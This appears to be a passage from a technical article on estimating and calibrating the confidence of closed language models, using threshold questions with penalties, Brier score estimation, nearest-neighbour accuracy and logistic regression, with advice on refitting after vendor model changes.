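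On average, a fitted function removes both the bias and any overconfidence in the model. The share has only a few possible values, so the same lookup table works, or a Platt curve if labels are scarce. The bias depends on the number of samples, so the function must be fitted with the same number per question that the user will take later. Sampling also makes the calibration set more expensive. Taking ten samples for each of 200 labelled questions requires 2,000 calls, which would cost $3.60 at the GPT-6.1 Sol prices and lengths above.

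When a model gives the same answer in all ten samples, no correction can separate wrong answers from right ones, because the agreement is the same.

### Asking yes-or-no questions about confidence

A model can reveal its confidence without stating a number if it has to decide whether an answer is worth a risk. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, passing earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected score of

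$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. The decision therefore gives one bit of information, namely whether the model's confidence is above the threshold. A penalty of 9 points corresponds to a threshold of 90%.

A single call is enough for a user who cares about only one threshold. The user puts the penalty in the prompt, grades some of the answers the model chooses to give, and raises the penalty if too few are right. If the model is overconfident, a penalty of 9 might give 80% accuracy on the answered questions, and reaching 90% might take a penalty of 30. Like temperature scaling, adjusting the penalty is a post-hoc correction that has one parameter and leaves the weights unchanged. It can fail if no penalty produces the required accuracy.

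Asking about several thresholds locates the confidence more precisely. Each reply halves the interval, so four questions narrow it to a sixteenth of the scale. A lookup table can then assign each interval its observed accuracy.

A user can measure a model's overconfidence across a dataset by asking, once per answer, whether its confidence exceeds a new threshold drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The threshold falls below a confidence of $p$ with probability $p$, so the share of "yes" replies is an unbiased estimate of the model's average confidence. For 400 answers, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points. Subtracting the accuracy on the same answers from this estimate shows how overconfident the model is.

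Two questions with independent random thresholds even give an unbiased estimate of the Brier score. With replies $b_1$ and $b_2$ (1 for yes, 0 for no) and outcome $y$, the estimate for one answer is

$$b_1 b_2 - 2 b_1 y + y$$

Its expected value is $p^2 - 2py + y$, which equals $(p-y)^2$ because $y$ is 0 or 1. The estimate is noisy for a single answer but accurate over many.

All of this assumes that the model has one underlying confidence and acts on it. Ghosh and colleagues' results make that doubtful, at least for small models. Their Qwen models often declined to answer questions on which they stated 90% confidence or more, although with a penalty of 2 points, answering is worthwhile above 67%. A model may also accept a bet at 90% and refuse it at 70%, which makes the result of halving the interval meaningless. Asking about several fixed thresholds and counting the "yes" replies is more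 robust, but takes more calls. These replies and stated confidence numbers each need their own fitted correction.

### Using the question and earlier results

A user without log-probabilities still has the question, which often contains information that the log-probabilities lack. In the earlier example with two topics, the user can tell the topics apart by reading the questions and give each topic its own confidence.

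When the topics have no labels, similar questions can take their place. An embedding model turns each question into a vector, and the user finds the graded questions whose vectors are closest. Since a small group gives a noisy accuracy, it helps to combine it with the overall accuracy $a$:

$$c = \frac{r + m a}{k + m}$$

Here $r$ is the number of the $k$ nearest questions that were answered correctly, and $m$ determines how strongly the estimate leans towards the average. With $k = 20$, $m = 10$ and an overall accuracy of 80%, a question with 19 correctly answered neighbours gets a confidence of 90%, and one with 13 gets 70%. The true values in the two-topic example are 95% and 65%, so the estimate recovers two-thirds of the difference despite leaning towards the average.

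The classifier by Mbacke and colleagues (August 2026) uses this kind of information. Looking up earlier results requires no extra call to the closed model, but it needs more graded answers than a Platt curve does, because each estimate depends on a small part of them. It also helps little with questions unlike any that have been graded.

The different signals can also go into one logistic regression,

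$$c = \sigma(w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3 + b)$$

where $s_1$ could be the stated confidence, $s_2$ the accuracy on similar questions and $s_3$ a second model's judgement. This has only four parameters, so a few hundred labels should be enough to fit it. The weights show which signals matter when the inputs are on comparable scales. If the fit gives the second model's judgement almost no weight, for example, the user can stop paying for it.

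Text-only corrections, like logit-based ones, can go out of date when a vendor changes the model. OpenAI's name "chat-latest" refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI replaced that model on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. A correction fitted in September would have needed refitting twice by December. Using a fixed model name reduces this risk but does not remove it. On 25 September, OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and Luna processed images without changing the models' names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Regrading a small sample of recent answers every month would catch any large change in accuracy.
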